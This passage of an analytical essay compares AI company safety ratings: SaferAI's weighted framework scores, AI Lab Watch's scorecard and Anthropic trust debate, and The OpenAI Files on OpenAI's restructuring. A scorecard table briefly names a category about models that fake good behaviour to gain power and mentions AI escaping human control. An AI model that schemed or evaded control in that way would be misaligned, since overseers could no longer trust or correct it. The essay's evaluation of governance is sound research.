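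Reading only the framework has also become more complicated because some companies now have more than one. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive.

### Seven possible scores, and the price of "may"

Each criterion has a checklist of what the framework should contain, and a coder gives it one of seven scores.

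| Score | What the coder found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | A partial answer with sparse details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including difficult cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The scale has smaller steps at both ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to separate a company that ignores a subject from one that barely mentions it, and thought the middle needed less precision.

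The scale's full definitions are slightly misleading, since the higher ones refer to how completely a company has implemented a practice, but the coders had only the companies' promises to assess. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion, which is a natural reading of the scale.

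One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. Each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement, and the full record exceeds 100,000 words. A company that objects to a score can find the exact passage that lost it marks, which is a considerable advantage over FLI's letter grades.

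The coders score "may" below "will" because they want companies to commit in advance. This matters especially for decision authority, because a company that writes "we will pause" instead of "we may pause" no longer leaves the decision to its executives. On some criteria, a company can also earn credit by letting outside auditors verify what it does.

The size of the penalty varies, and it can be invisible in the score. On the criterion about halting work when safeguards fall short, Stelling and colleagues report 50% for both OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI firmly commits to "halt further development" at critical capability levels but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI hedges heavily, writing only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Readers have to check the written reasons for the scores to see this difference.

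Some people in the field defend flexible wording because they think rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. But their scoring is meant to help outsiders hold the company to account, and laws such as California's SB 53 increasingly use frameworks for that purpose too. Readers who think frameworks should mainly guide a company's own staff have a reason to take the low scores less seriously.

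### How the governance score adds up

SaferAI divides risk governance into six parts, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also uses for its Risk Governance indicator. FLI's website lists SaferAI's July 2025 governance scores for five companies. The table shows the parts, their weights and Anthropic's results.

| Part | What its criteria cover | Weight within governance | Share of overall score | Anthropic |
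|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Risk owners, a management risk committee, go/no-go rules, procedures for incidents | 25% | 6.25% | 44% |
| Advice and challenge | A risk officer, an advisory committee, people who can challenge management, risk tracking and reporting, a central risk team | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Audit | Internal and external auditors | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Oversight | A board committee, bodies outside the board | 20% | 5% | 50% |
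| Culture | Leaders' stated commitment, staff habits, freedom to speak up | 10% | 2.5% | 63% |
| Transparency | Public reporting on risks and governance, sharing information with governments and other companies | 5% | 1.25% | 72% |

The structure follows the risk management principle that people who take risks should not be the only ones who judge them. A risk owner is the executive who makes decisions about a particular risk and answers for it. A risk officer makes sure the process works and challenges the owners, so under SaferAI's criterion, the officer should not own the risks. Auditors outside the chain of command check both.

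To get Anthropic's governance score, multiply each part by its weight and add the results:

0.25 × 44 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63 + 0.05 × 72 = 47.9

SaferAI rounds this to 48%. Anthropic scores best on culture and transparency, but those parts have so little weight that they contribute fewer than ten of its 48 points.

The go/no-go criterion is one of four in the decision-making part, all with equal weight. Decision-making is a quarter of governance, and governance is a quarter of the overall score:

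0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0156

The rule for whether a model may proceed accounts for about 1.6% of a company's rating, almost exactly the share it would have if all 65 criteria counted equally. Covering the main risks in the research literature counts for 5%, about three times as much.

Other criteria also relate to who can stop a model, and some of them have larger weights. These shares follow from the weights in the study by Stelling and colleagues.

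| Criterion | Group | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| A policy to halt work if safeguards fall short | Risk analysis and evaluation | 3.3% |
| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | Risk governance | 2.5% |
| An oversight body outside the board | Risk governance | 2.5% |
| Clear owners for each risk | Risk governance | 1.6% |
| A risk committee at management level | Risk governance | 1.6% |
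| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Risk governance | 1.6% |
| A committee that advises management on risk | Risk governance | 0.8% |
| People who can challenge management | Risk governance | 0.8% |

Together they make up almost 15% of the rating, by a rough estimate. The equivalent estimate for FLI's index, with equal weights, was 8%, so SaferAI's rating is more sensitive to decision authority.

The July 2025 scores show that the total can easily mislead. Meta scored 75% on go/no-go rules and xAI scored 10%, yet xAI scored higher on governance overall, 23% to Meta's 15%, because it had high marks for naming risk owners, for its procedures after an incident and for letting staff speak up. The 65-point difference in how clearly the two companies explained their launch decisions accounted for one percentage point of the overall rating.

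The go/no-go criterion covers how clearly a company describes the way it makes its main development and release decisions, and on what basis. A company where the chief executive decides alone could therefore score well by explaining the procedure plainly. Anthropic and OpenAI both get 75% in the later study, although Anthropic's framework at the time left the final determination to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's left it to the company's leadership. The separate scores for oversight and challenge cover whether someone else can intervene.

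### Twelve companies and one imaginary one

The study covers the twelve companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework and then did so. It leaves out companies without one, such as Mistral, which signed in Seoul but had published nothing when SaferAI did its scoring. FLI did grade Mistral, giving it an F.

Stelling and colleagues give one set of governance figures in the results tables and another in the discussion. The figures in the discussion match the detailed table in the appendix.

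| Company | Overall score | Governance, results tables | Governance, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 27% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 23% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 10% |
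| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | not given |
| Best of all peers | 51% | 75% | 78% |

The differences are small and leave the top six in the same order, though xAI passes Naver for seventh place in the appendix. Most of the differences come from a few criteria scored differently in the text and the appendix. Microsoft's score for internal audit is 50% in the text and 75% in the appendix. Internal audit is a tenth of the governance score, so this accounts for 2.5 points of Microsoft's difference. The same discrepancy accounts for the whole difference between 75% and 78% in the bottom row. xAI's score for naming risk owners is 25% in one place and 75% in the other. The most likely explanation is that the team changed some scores during revision and did not update every part of the paper.

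Most companies describe how they reach a decision but name nobody whose job is to contest it. Within decision-making, companies score highest on go/no-go rules, where six score 75% and only xAI and Cohere score as low as 10%. The median score is 0% for both a management-level risk committee and an executive risk officer. Seven companies score 10% or less for having people who can challenge management, and nine score 10% or less for a board committee.

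Smaller companies fill some of these gaps in their published frameworks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores only 10% overall but gets 90% for board oversight because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, gets 50% for risk management teams with the authority to intervene, and no company scores higher on having a central risk function.

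The bottom row of the table scores a hypothetical company that combines the best practices of the twelve real ones. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and applied the usual weights. In decision-making, the hypothetical company has Microsoft's risk owners (75%), G42's management committee (90%), the go/no-go rules of the six top scorers (75%) and NVIDIA's emergency plans, which include regular safety drills (75%), for an average of 79%. It would score 75% on governance as a whole, while the median real company scores 20%.

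| Group of criteria | Best of all peers | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 11 |

A hypothetical company that combined every developer's best practices would always score above the median, so that gap alone proves little. The contrast between risk analysis and governance is more informative. In risk analysis, even the hypothetical company scores only 28%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. Nobody has a settled way to express the danger of an AI model as a probability and a quantity of harm. By contrast, banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and at least one AI company has a fairly good version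 of almost every governance item on the list. Stelling and colleagues therefore think the governance gap may reflect a failure to adopt known practices.

This reading is plausible, but the study also supports a less damning one. Some companies may follow good practices that their frameworks don't describe. Microsoft and Amazon score only 24% and 22%, though both are large corporations with established governance. Amazon gets 0% for internal audit because of what its framework omits, which isn't evidence that the company has no auditors. A company could quickly fix such omissions without changing who makes its decisions.

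The high scores are also open to doubt. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which the paper treats as the leading five. The paper points out that a company further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out its promises, and so can make ambitious ones more easily. For example, a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model soon can easily promise to let a committee block one.

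### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, ranks second on governance and third overall, above Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a one-sentence footnote to both the list of companies and the overall ranking. They don't discuss it in their limitations section, and they don't say in their account of the scoring process whether anyone who had worked with G42 also scored its framework.

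The conflict of interest could have raised G42's scores without any dishonesty, because people who know a rating system's criteria can help a client write a document that meets them. G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board, whose members are two executives in charge of responsible AI, the executive who runs technology risk and the company's top lawyer. For this board, G42 gets 90% on the management risk committee criterion, where no other company gets more than 25%. It also gets 90% for promising annual external audits, the highest score on that criterion.

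SaferAI doesn't seem to have favoured G42 throughout. It gives G42 0% for oversight by the board and by bodies outside it, and G42's overall score is ten points below Anthropic's. SaferAI also publishes the quotations and reasons behind each score. Even so, G42's second place depends on very few judgments. If a sceptical coder gave G42's committee 25%, the score Meta gets for mentioning a leadership team, G42's governance score would fall from 38% to 34% and OpenAI would overtake it. G42's score for internal audit is 50% in the appendix, 25% in one passage of the text and 10% in another.

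The study's main finding on governance, that the twelve frameworks vary widely in what they promise, does not depend on G42's rank. Removing G42 and recalculating lowers the best-of-peers score from 75% to about 70%, because no other company has a comparable committee. The median also falls, from 20% to 17%, so the gap hardly changes.

### Promises taken at face value

SaferAI's method can underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that promises a lot. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this but partly defend the method. They chose practices that they think companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, read literally, probably describes inadequate risk management. Companies may object that detailed promises expose them to lawsuits, but they answer that this exposure is part of being accountable. That is a fair answer to a company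 that wants public trust, but it doesn't help an outsider find out who decided on the last release.

The criteria also test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can earn marks for thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. It can also earn marks for a management risk committee by designating a body that decides on risk, even if the members couldn't outvote the chief executive or would lose their jobs for doing so.

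Reasonable people can disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. Anthropic's score for naming risk owners rose from 25% in the July 2025 table to 50% in the study, though Anthropic kept the same framework in force from May 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI's score for go/no-go rules rose from 50% to 75%, though the study still cites OpenAI's April 2025 framework. Each of these changes moves a company's overall score by only 0.4 points. With so many criteria, a disagreement about one of them barely affects the total, but a coder who is consistently strict or lenient can still shift it.

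Stelling and colleagues reduced that danger by having two more people review every score and discussing disagreements until few remained. This makes the scores more consistent across companies. It is a weaker check than having two people score each framework independently, because a reviewer who starts from someone else's 50% is likely to find it reasonable.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued new frameworks, so the study's scores describe older documents. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions after the one in the study, the latest dated 8 July 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

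The published weights limit how much these two changes could affect Anthropic's score. Anthropic had 50% on the criterion about halting work, which counts for 3.25% of the total, so dropping to zero would lower its score by 1.6 points. It had 75% on both external audit and oversight from outside the board, and full marks on both would add about 1.3 points. Under SaferAI's system, Anthropic could give up its promise to stop on its own, give the Trust more say in outside reviews, and keep almost the same score.

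## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's weighted scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman drew up his own list of actions that would reduce the risk of an AI company causing a catastrophe, whereas SaferAI took its criteria from nuclear power and aviation. He then looked for public information on which companies were taking those actions. On AI Lab Watch, he says he weights the actions and their categories by how much they currently matter for safety and how much signal they give. An important precaution that outsiders can't observe may therefore count for little. He calls the weights and scores "largely judgment calls".

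Stein-Perlman originally hoped the 2024 version would attract public attention. A few weeks before launch, he realised it was not on track to do so, and he put it online largely to get feedback and decide whether to continue. He told readers that a scorecard built for attention would need a credible organisation behind it, recognisable experts doing the scoring and less emphasis on existential risk. He expected someone else to produce one soon. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published their first ratings before the end of 2024, and FLI later reused AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research.

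### Internal governance in the 2024 version

When the first scorecard launched, a commenter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored an earlier California AI bill, SB 1047, reviewed its internal governance category. By the commenter's count, about 30% of the category's marks were for whistleblower policies and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising the company. Much of the rest seemed to depend on whether a company was a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. The commenter was surprised to find no marks for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, both of which SaferAI now scores.

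The commenter also thought the category ranked companies wrongly on how easily one leader can act alone. In the commenter's view, layers of procedure at Microsoft and Google make this harder than at a start-up, and their chief executives are easier to dismiss than OpenAI's. The commenter also thought that being a public benefit corporation mainly makes a company harder to sue. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and said he disagreed with some of the facts, but his reply did not list which ones.

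The commenter had a point, because layers of procedure can slow a company's launch whatever is in its charter, and its legal form is a poor guide to whether it has them. But size doesn't guarantee a check on the person at the top either, and the commenter also mentioned how firmly Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta.

Scores depended heavily on what a company had published, as the whistleblowing criterion shows. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which has campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, named OpenAI as an exception because most had not. Suppose, for illustration, that a rater gives OpenAI full marks for its policy and Google, which has published only a general code of conduct, a third of the marks. The criterion makes up 30% of the category, so OpenAI gains 30 points and Google 10. FLI's staff, who could also use Google's survey answers, rated the two policies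 almost equal. The 20-point gap would reflect what each company had published and be a poor measure of how well it protects its staff.

Stein-Perlman sent several companies questions about things that weren't on the public record, including some about decision authority. He asked Google DeepMind what powers its safety councils have, and whether Google can do what it wants with DeepMind "when push comes to shove". He asked Meta whether any level of risk would make it stop publishing its models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model. A week later he had almost no answers, though he said he hadn't tried hard to get them and didn't mean to shame anyone.

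### Seven categories in 2025, none of them governance

The version that Stein-Perlman built from scratch in May 2025 has no governance category. The table shows its seven categories, with their weights and two companies' scores as of 13 July 2025.

| Category | What a company should do | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 32% |
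| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour to gain power | 21% | 3% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Publish research and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | Stop users from causing catastrophes with a model | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Protect models from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | Report incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 32% |
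| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **100%** | **27%** | **17%** |

None of the category descriptions mentions a board, a veto or the person who approves a release. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from two categories:

- Boosting safety research: 0.14 × (68 − 37) = 4.3 points
- Risk assessment: 0.27 × (44 − 32) = 3.2 points

Together they account for three quarters of the ten-point difference. Google DeepMind came between the two companies with 21%, and Meta got 5%.

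Stein-Perlman gave no reason for dropping governance when he announced the new version, but his rule about signal suggests one. In 2024 a reader asked for a transparency category that covered whether a company tells the public enough to judge its governance and safety culture. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to show that these were adequate, ideally something a rater could score without much private judgment. The reader suggested anonymous staff surveys, public disagreement among directors and executives, and the important governance documents. If few companies publish such things, a governance category has little to measure. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Stein-Perlman gave 21% of the weight to preventing scheming, where no company scored more than 8%.

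The omission is odd because Stein-Perlman, commenting on a Google DeepMind safety plan in 2025, wrote that safety there was limited more by leaders' willingness to accept moderately costly measures than by the quality of the safety team's plans. He thought the same of Anthropic. A company's actions, such as paying for thorough testing, do show what its leaders have been willing to accept, which partly defends the scorecard. But they give little help in predicting what happens when a precaution becomes much more expensive or the chief executive leaves, and those are the cases in which a binding veto would matter.

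Stein-Perlman continued to cover governance elsewhere on the site, on pages about companies' commitments and what he called integrity incidents. In *AI companies' commitments*, he says the commitments page isn't connected to the scorecard.

### Can Anthropic's investors overrule its trust?

Stein-Perlman's most detailed work on decision authority was a May 2024 blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's five members will eventually be able to choose a majority of the company's board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside counsel, give a fuller account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Stein-Perlman compared these two texts and a Vox article, and explained his doubts about the trust's power in the post.

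Stein-Perlman's main concern was a clause that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority must be, and he thought that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold a large fraction of the shares. The threshold determines how much support those investors would need from other stockholders. If two investors held 30% of the votes (an invented figure), they would need another 37 percentage points to reach two-thirds but 55 to reach 85%. The investors might never have to use the power, because trustees who know about it may avoid provoking them.

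He was also unsure what to make of a provision that lets the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. A reader offered a fairly harmless explanation. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees misbehave, but a trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries, so somebody else needs that right. The reader couldn't tell whether the provision also included the right to dissolve the trust.

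Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic for specific evidence:

- the trust agreement itself, or at least the percentages and the rules for changing the trust's powers
- a commitment to announce any changes publicly
- whether and when the trust had elected directors, since Vox had reported that it would choose one in autumn 2023 and Anthropic had not said whether it did

He objected to the secrecy, and suggested that it might be enough for an auditor to read the agreement and publish an impression of it. He wasn't arguing that the trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that someone might need to intervene if it went wrong.

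Stein-Perlman concluded from that secrecy that Anthropic was probably withholding the details because they would look bad. Another reader suggested that the details might instead show that the trust had strong powers, which could alarm investors who remembered November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he soon returned. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasts of the trust's independence, and that he had never heard anyone there give this explanation. His reply weakens the alternative without ruling it out, because a company can advertise a trust's independence and still prefer not to publish the terms.

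The longest argument was about the word "powerless". One commenter would use it only if investors could easily override the trust, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. The commenter argued that a body with legal and political limits on its power still has power, just as a president does when the legislature can override vetoes. Stein-Perlman answered that the public information was consistent with investors who "hold an axe over the Trust", and that "maybe powerless" described that situation fairly. They hardly disagreed about the documents, but the commenter was describing the trust's formal authority while Stein-Perlman was asking what it could do against determined investors.

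Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told Stein-Perlman to expect more information about the company's governance. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust arrangement, and called this power a "kill switch". The report supports Stein-Perlman's reading of the clause but doesn't settle how free the trustees are in practice, which also depends on how many investors would have to agree and what they want.

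The 2025 scorecard did not count any of this work. Anthropic could not have earned marks in any category for the trust's power over the board, whatever it disclosed about the trust.

### What readers objected to

Stein-Perlman said of the 2025 version that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", and a reader asked why the site then had so many of them. He answered that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would lose real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant.

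AI Lab Watch's scores are based on judgment calls, so they are less precise than they look. A reader can reasonably take Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment and Meta's 1% as a sign of a large difference, but the gap between Anthropic's 3% and OpenAI's 2% for preventing scheming means almost nothing.

The treatment of open release drew a different complaint. In 2024 companies earned marks in the deployment category for offering their most powerful models only through a controlled service, or at least for naming a risk assessment result that would make them stop publishing weights. A reader pointed out that the category also required measures, such as checking who users are, that no company can consistently enforce once its weights are public. A company could therefore lose marks after publishing a model's weights, even if a careful assessment had found little danger. The commenter from the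 Center for AI Safety added that Meta had held back some image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was evidently weighing risks and benefits.

Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He had spent little time on the problem because he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score, and he admitted that some statements on his site contradicted the principle he was now defending. Some penalty for publishing weights is arguably justified, because the company can't reverse that decision. A better criterion would score this loss of control separately from whether publishing was a good decision.

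The same commenter wanted the scorecard to grade how companies respond to legislation, and thought some had been much more hostile to SB 1047 than others. Stein-Perlman offered to link to a good account of the companies' advocacy and perhaps defer to it. He told another reader who raised the subject that he was nervous about litigating rumours. The redesigned scorecard still had no policy category, but he eventually wrote his own account, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), in which he concluded that every American frontier developer opposes strong regulation to some degree.

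Readers also complained that the 2024 scorecard was too concerned with AI systems escaping human control, and that it underrated Google's security. The redesign made the emphasis on control more explicit, with scheming as the second most heavily weighted category. Stein-Perlman shared the impression that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic, but he couldn't find objective criteria that would show it from public information, so he published scores that he knew didn't reflect it.

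### The limits of a single rater

The main advantage of a single rater over a panel is consistency. If Stein-Perlman is strict about vague promises, he is likely to be strict with every company, whereas a change in who sits on FLI's panel can change a company's grade even when nothing has changed at the company. He can also correct a mistake the same day without consulting anyone.

No second person scored the companies independently, and most of the checking happened in public after the scores were online. Readers found the contradiction over open weights. When one of them asked for a version to experiment with, Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet and found that some overall scores on the site were a point too low, probably because the site rounded down. After Hatfield-Dodds sent corrections, Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48, although the company itself hadn't changed. Such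 corrections favour companies whose employees read the site and send them.

He also wrote little criticism of xAI and Meta, explaining in July 2025 that they did so little about safety that there was less to write about. People who read only his blog would have seen far more criticism of the companies that disclosed more. The scorecard partly makes up for this by showing xAI's and Meta's low percentages next to the other companies' scores.

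Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. Reletter's directory page *AI Lab Watch* lists 20 issues of his newsletter, and the last, from that month, is the one on policy advocacy. A project like this depends heavily on one person's circumstances, whereas an organisation can hire a replacement. Larks, a forum writer who had reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years, stopped partly because the work took too much time and partly because of a growing number of conflicts of interest. AI Lab Watch ended five months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and almost a year before OpenAI paused work on Astra.

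## The OpenAI Files and other records that give no score

Stein-Perlman kept publishing scores despite his doubts about them, but the two groups behind *The OpenAI Files* (2025) published none. Their website is an organised compilation of evidence about one company. They still judge the company through the evidence they chose and the headings they put over it.

### The makers and their material

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Field reports in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* that Johnston had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month turning it into a report. The other group, the Tech Oversight Project, watches large technology companies.

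The groups published the OpenAI Files on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to restructure its for-profit arm and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to let it. They wanted OpenAI to keep its cap on investors' returns, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight. In its press release, the Tech Oversight Project also urged lawmakers and regulators to treat OpenAI as warily as they do other big technology companies.

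The groups say on the home page that they received no funding or help from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. This addresses the most obvious suspicion, since Musk was suing OpenAI and ran a rival, but the page doesn't name the actual donors, so readers can't consider their interests. OpenAI's lawyers later used legal demands to ask the Midas Project about funding.

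The site's four main parts cover the restructuring, the integrity of chief executive Sam Altman, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The home page sets an old OpenAI statement, labeled "Then", next to a newer one, labeled "Now". It also shows press reports and remarks by former executives, with links to the originals, and ends with proposals for better governance, higher standards for leaders and wider sharing of AI's benefits.

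Most of this material was already public, so the site's main contribution is bringing it together. Some of it is the makers' own reconstruction. Field notes that the site includes their "best guess" at OpenAI's corporate structure, which suggests that outsiders could establish little even about who owned what. The makers don't seem to have kept the site up to date, since a copy of the home page stored in March 2026 still gives 18 June 2025 as the date of the last update.

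### From a 2019 promise to a claim about the board

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit board's control of the company, and in May 2025 it reversed course. The site's main claim about decision authority, based on the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project's reading of the details, is that the board would still lose some of the authority it needed to hold OpenAI to its mission. That mission is to make sure everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work.

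| Step in the argument | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| In 2019 OpenAI said its structure put the mission ahead of investors' returns | OpenAI's announcement of its capped-profit company | Documented |
| In December 2024 it planned a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with others | OpenAI's own post | Documented |
| In May 2025 it said the nonprofit would keep control | OpenAI's change of plan, reported in the press | Documented |
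| The board would have less authority than before | A comparison of the two legal forms | Inferred, on good grounds |
| The remaining authority would be too little | The makers' judgment | Inferred |

The fourth step is reasonable because the nonprofit had managed the company directly. In a public benefit corporation, the corporation's own directors manage it, and a nonprofit that controls the corporation does so mainly by choosing those directors. Before the reversal, an open letter to the two attorneys general from Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, opposed moving control over the development and deployment of AGI away from the nonprofit. Fortune reported that the signatories also warned that the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public as OpenAI's beneficiary.

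The last step depended on terms that were still unsettled in June 2025, so the site could only raise it as an open question. A board that can appoint and remove directors may be strong or weak, depending on whether it can also see test results, block a release or hire its own staff.

The layout makes the case look stronger than it was. The statement under "Now" dates from December 2024, before the reversal. The text above it does say that the nonprofit would keep control "in some limited sense", but a reader who compares only the two quotations would miss this.

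On the board's control over Altman, the home page links to a *Washington Post* report that senior employees' complaints were a major factor in the board's decision to dismiss him in November 2023. His dismissal and quick return are well documented, and they show that the board had the formal power to remove its chief executive but could not make the decision last. The home page also includes remarks that *The Atlantic* attributed to two former executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever reportedly didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". These remarks are good evidence that senior colleagues distrusted Altman, but they don't establish who made the final decision on any particular model.

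### Business interests on the board

The press release claims that directors with "significant potential conflicts of interest" were overseeing the restructuring. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* summarises the site's account of the outside interests of Altman and two other directors, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Bret Taylor, who chaired the board. Taylor also ran Sierra, a start-up selling AI agents for customer service. Ogunlesi ran Global Infrastructure Partners, which invested in data centres and other infrastructure.

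Those jobs are public record. It is easy to infer that the two men's companies would gain if OpenAI grew, since both do better when the AI industry expands. It is harder to show that the gain depended on the restructuring, because Sierra could buy AI models from OpenAI under either legal structure. A possible link is the site's claim that investors had made their funding conditional on the changes. If OpenAI needed that money to grow, companies that profit from its growth had an interest in the restructuring.

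None of this shows that an outside interest changed a director's vote, as the word "potential" indicates. But conflict-of-interest rules exist partly because nobody can prove that kind of influence. They normally require directors to disclose an interest and sometimes to stay out of the decision. Minutes showing who took part in the discussions would therefore be better evidence than a list of directors' other jobs.

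The same press release is less cautious elsewhere. In it, Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, accuses Altman of having "engaged in self-dealing". A list of outside interests can't support that allegation of misconduct without evidence about particular transactions.

### Judging without numbers

A compilation involves many of the same choices as a scorecard, but no published rule governs them. The makers chose to examine only OpenAI and to collect "documented concerns", so a well-run safety review had no obvious place on the site. They also chose which articles and statements about OpenAI to include, and readers can't see what they left out.

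Some headings convey judgments, as grades do. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI insiders were speaking out about "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The home page cites the article under the heading "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy", which omits the attribution to insiders and presents their description as a finding.

The total of more than 200 sources can also mislead, because several newspapers may describe one event, perhaps after speaking to the same people. Ten articles about Altman's dismissal wouldn't be ten independent reasons to think the board was weak.

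A compilation can still reveal conduct that a company's formal documents leave out. The OpenAI Files site quotes a 2024 Vox report on OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred former staff from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. The equity at stake was likely worth millions of dollars. Someone grading OpenAI's policy for reporting concerns would not have found these terms in it.

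The OpenAI Files site doesn't compare OpenAI with its rivals, which is a serious weakness. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI was governed worse than they were or only covered more thoroughly by reporters. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, published within weeks of the site, graded OpenAI's governance above Google DeepMind's and Meta's, and neither of those companies had a comparable website about its failings.

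These records also have no rule for handling evidence that counts against a charge. Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, and testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. Kolter said there had been no pushback. The testimony comes from the committee's own chair and includes no dates or model names, so it is far from conclusive. But anyone scoring board oversight would have to take it into account, whereas someone adding to a list of concerns could leave it out.

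### What the restructuring changed

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 after obtaining 20 concessions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that they acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. In November, Not For Private Gain published a comparison showing which earlier protections survived.

| Protection | Before | As planned | After October 2025 |
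|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Yes, because the nonprofit managed the company | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's control functions and the 20 concessions |
| A commitment to a majority of independent directors | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| The nonprofit governs AGI once OpenAI develops it | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI promises to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, instead of competing | Yes | Not by default | Yes |

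The outcome only partly confirmed the fears of June 2025. The nonprofit lost its future authority over AGI but kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

The site was right about the profit cap, which disappeared. OpenAI originally limited investors' returns to 100 times their money, and by 2023 it allowed that limit to rise by 20% a year, according to The Express Tribune. At that rate, the limit would double in about four years and pass 600 times after ten (100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619), so the cap was already becoming a much weaker constraint. In exchange for the cap's removal, the nonprofit received shares that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

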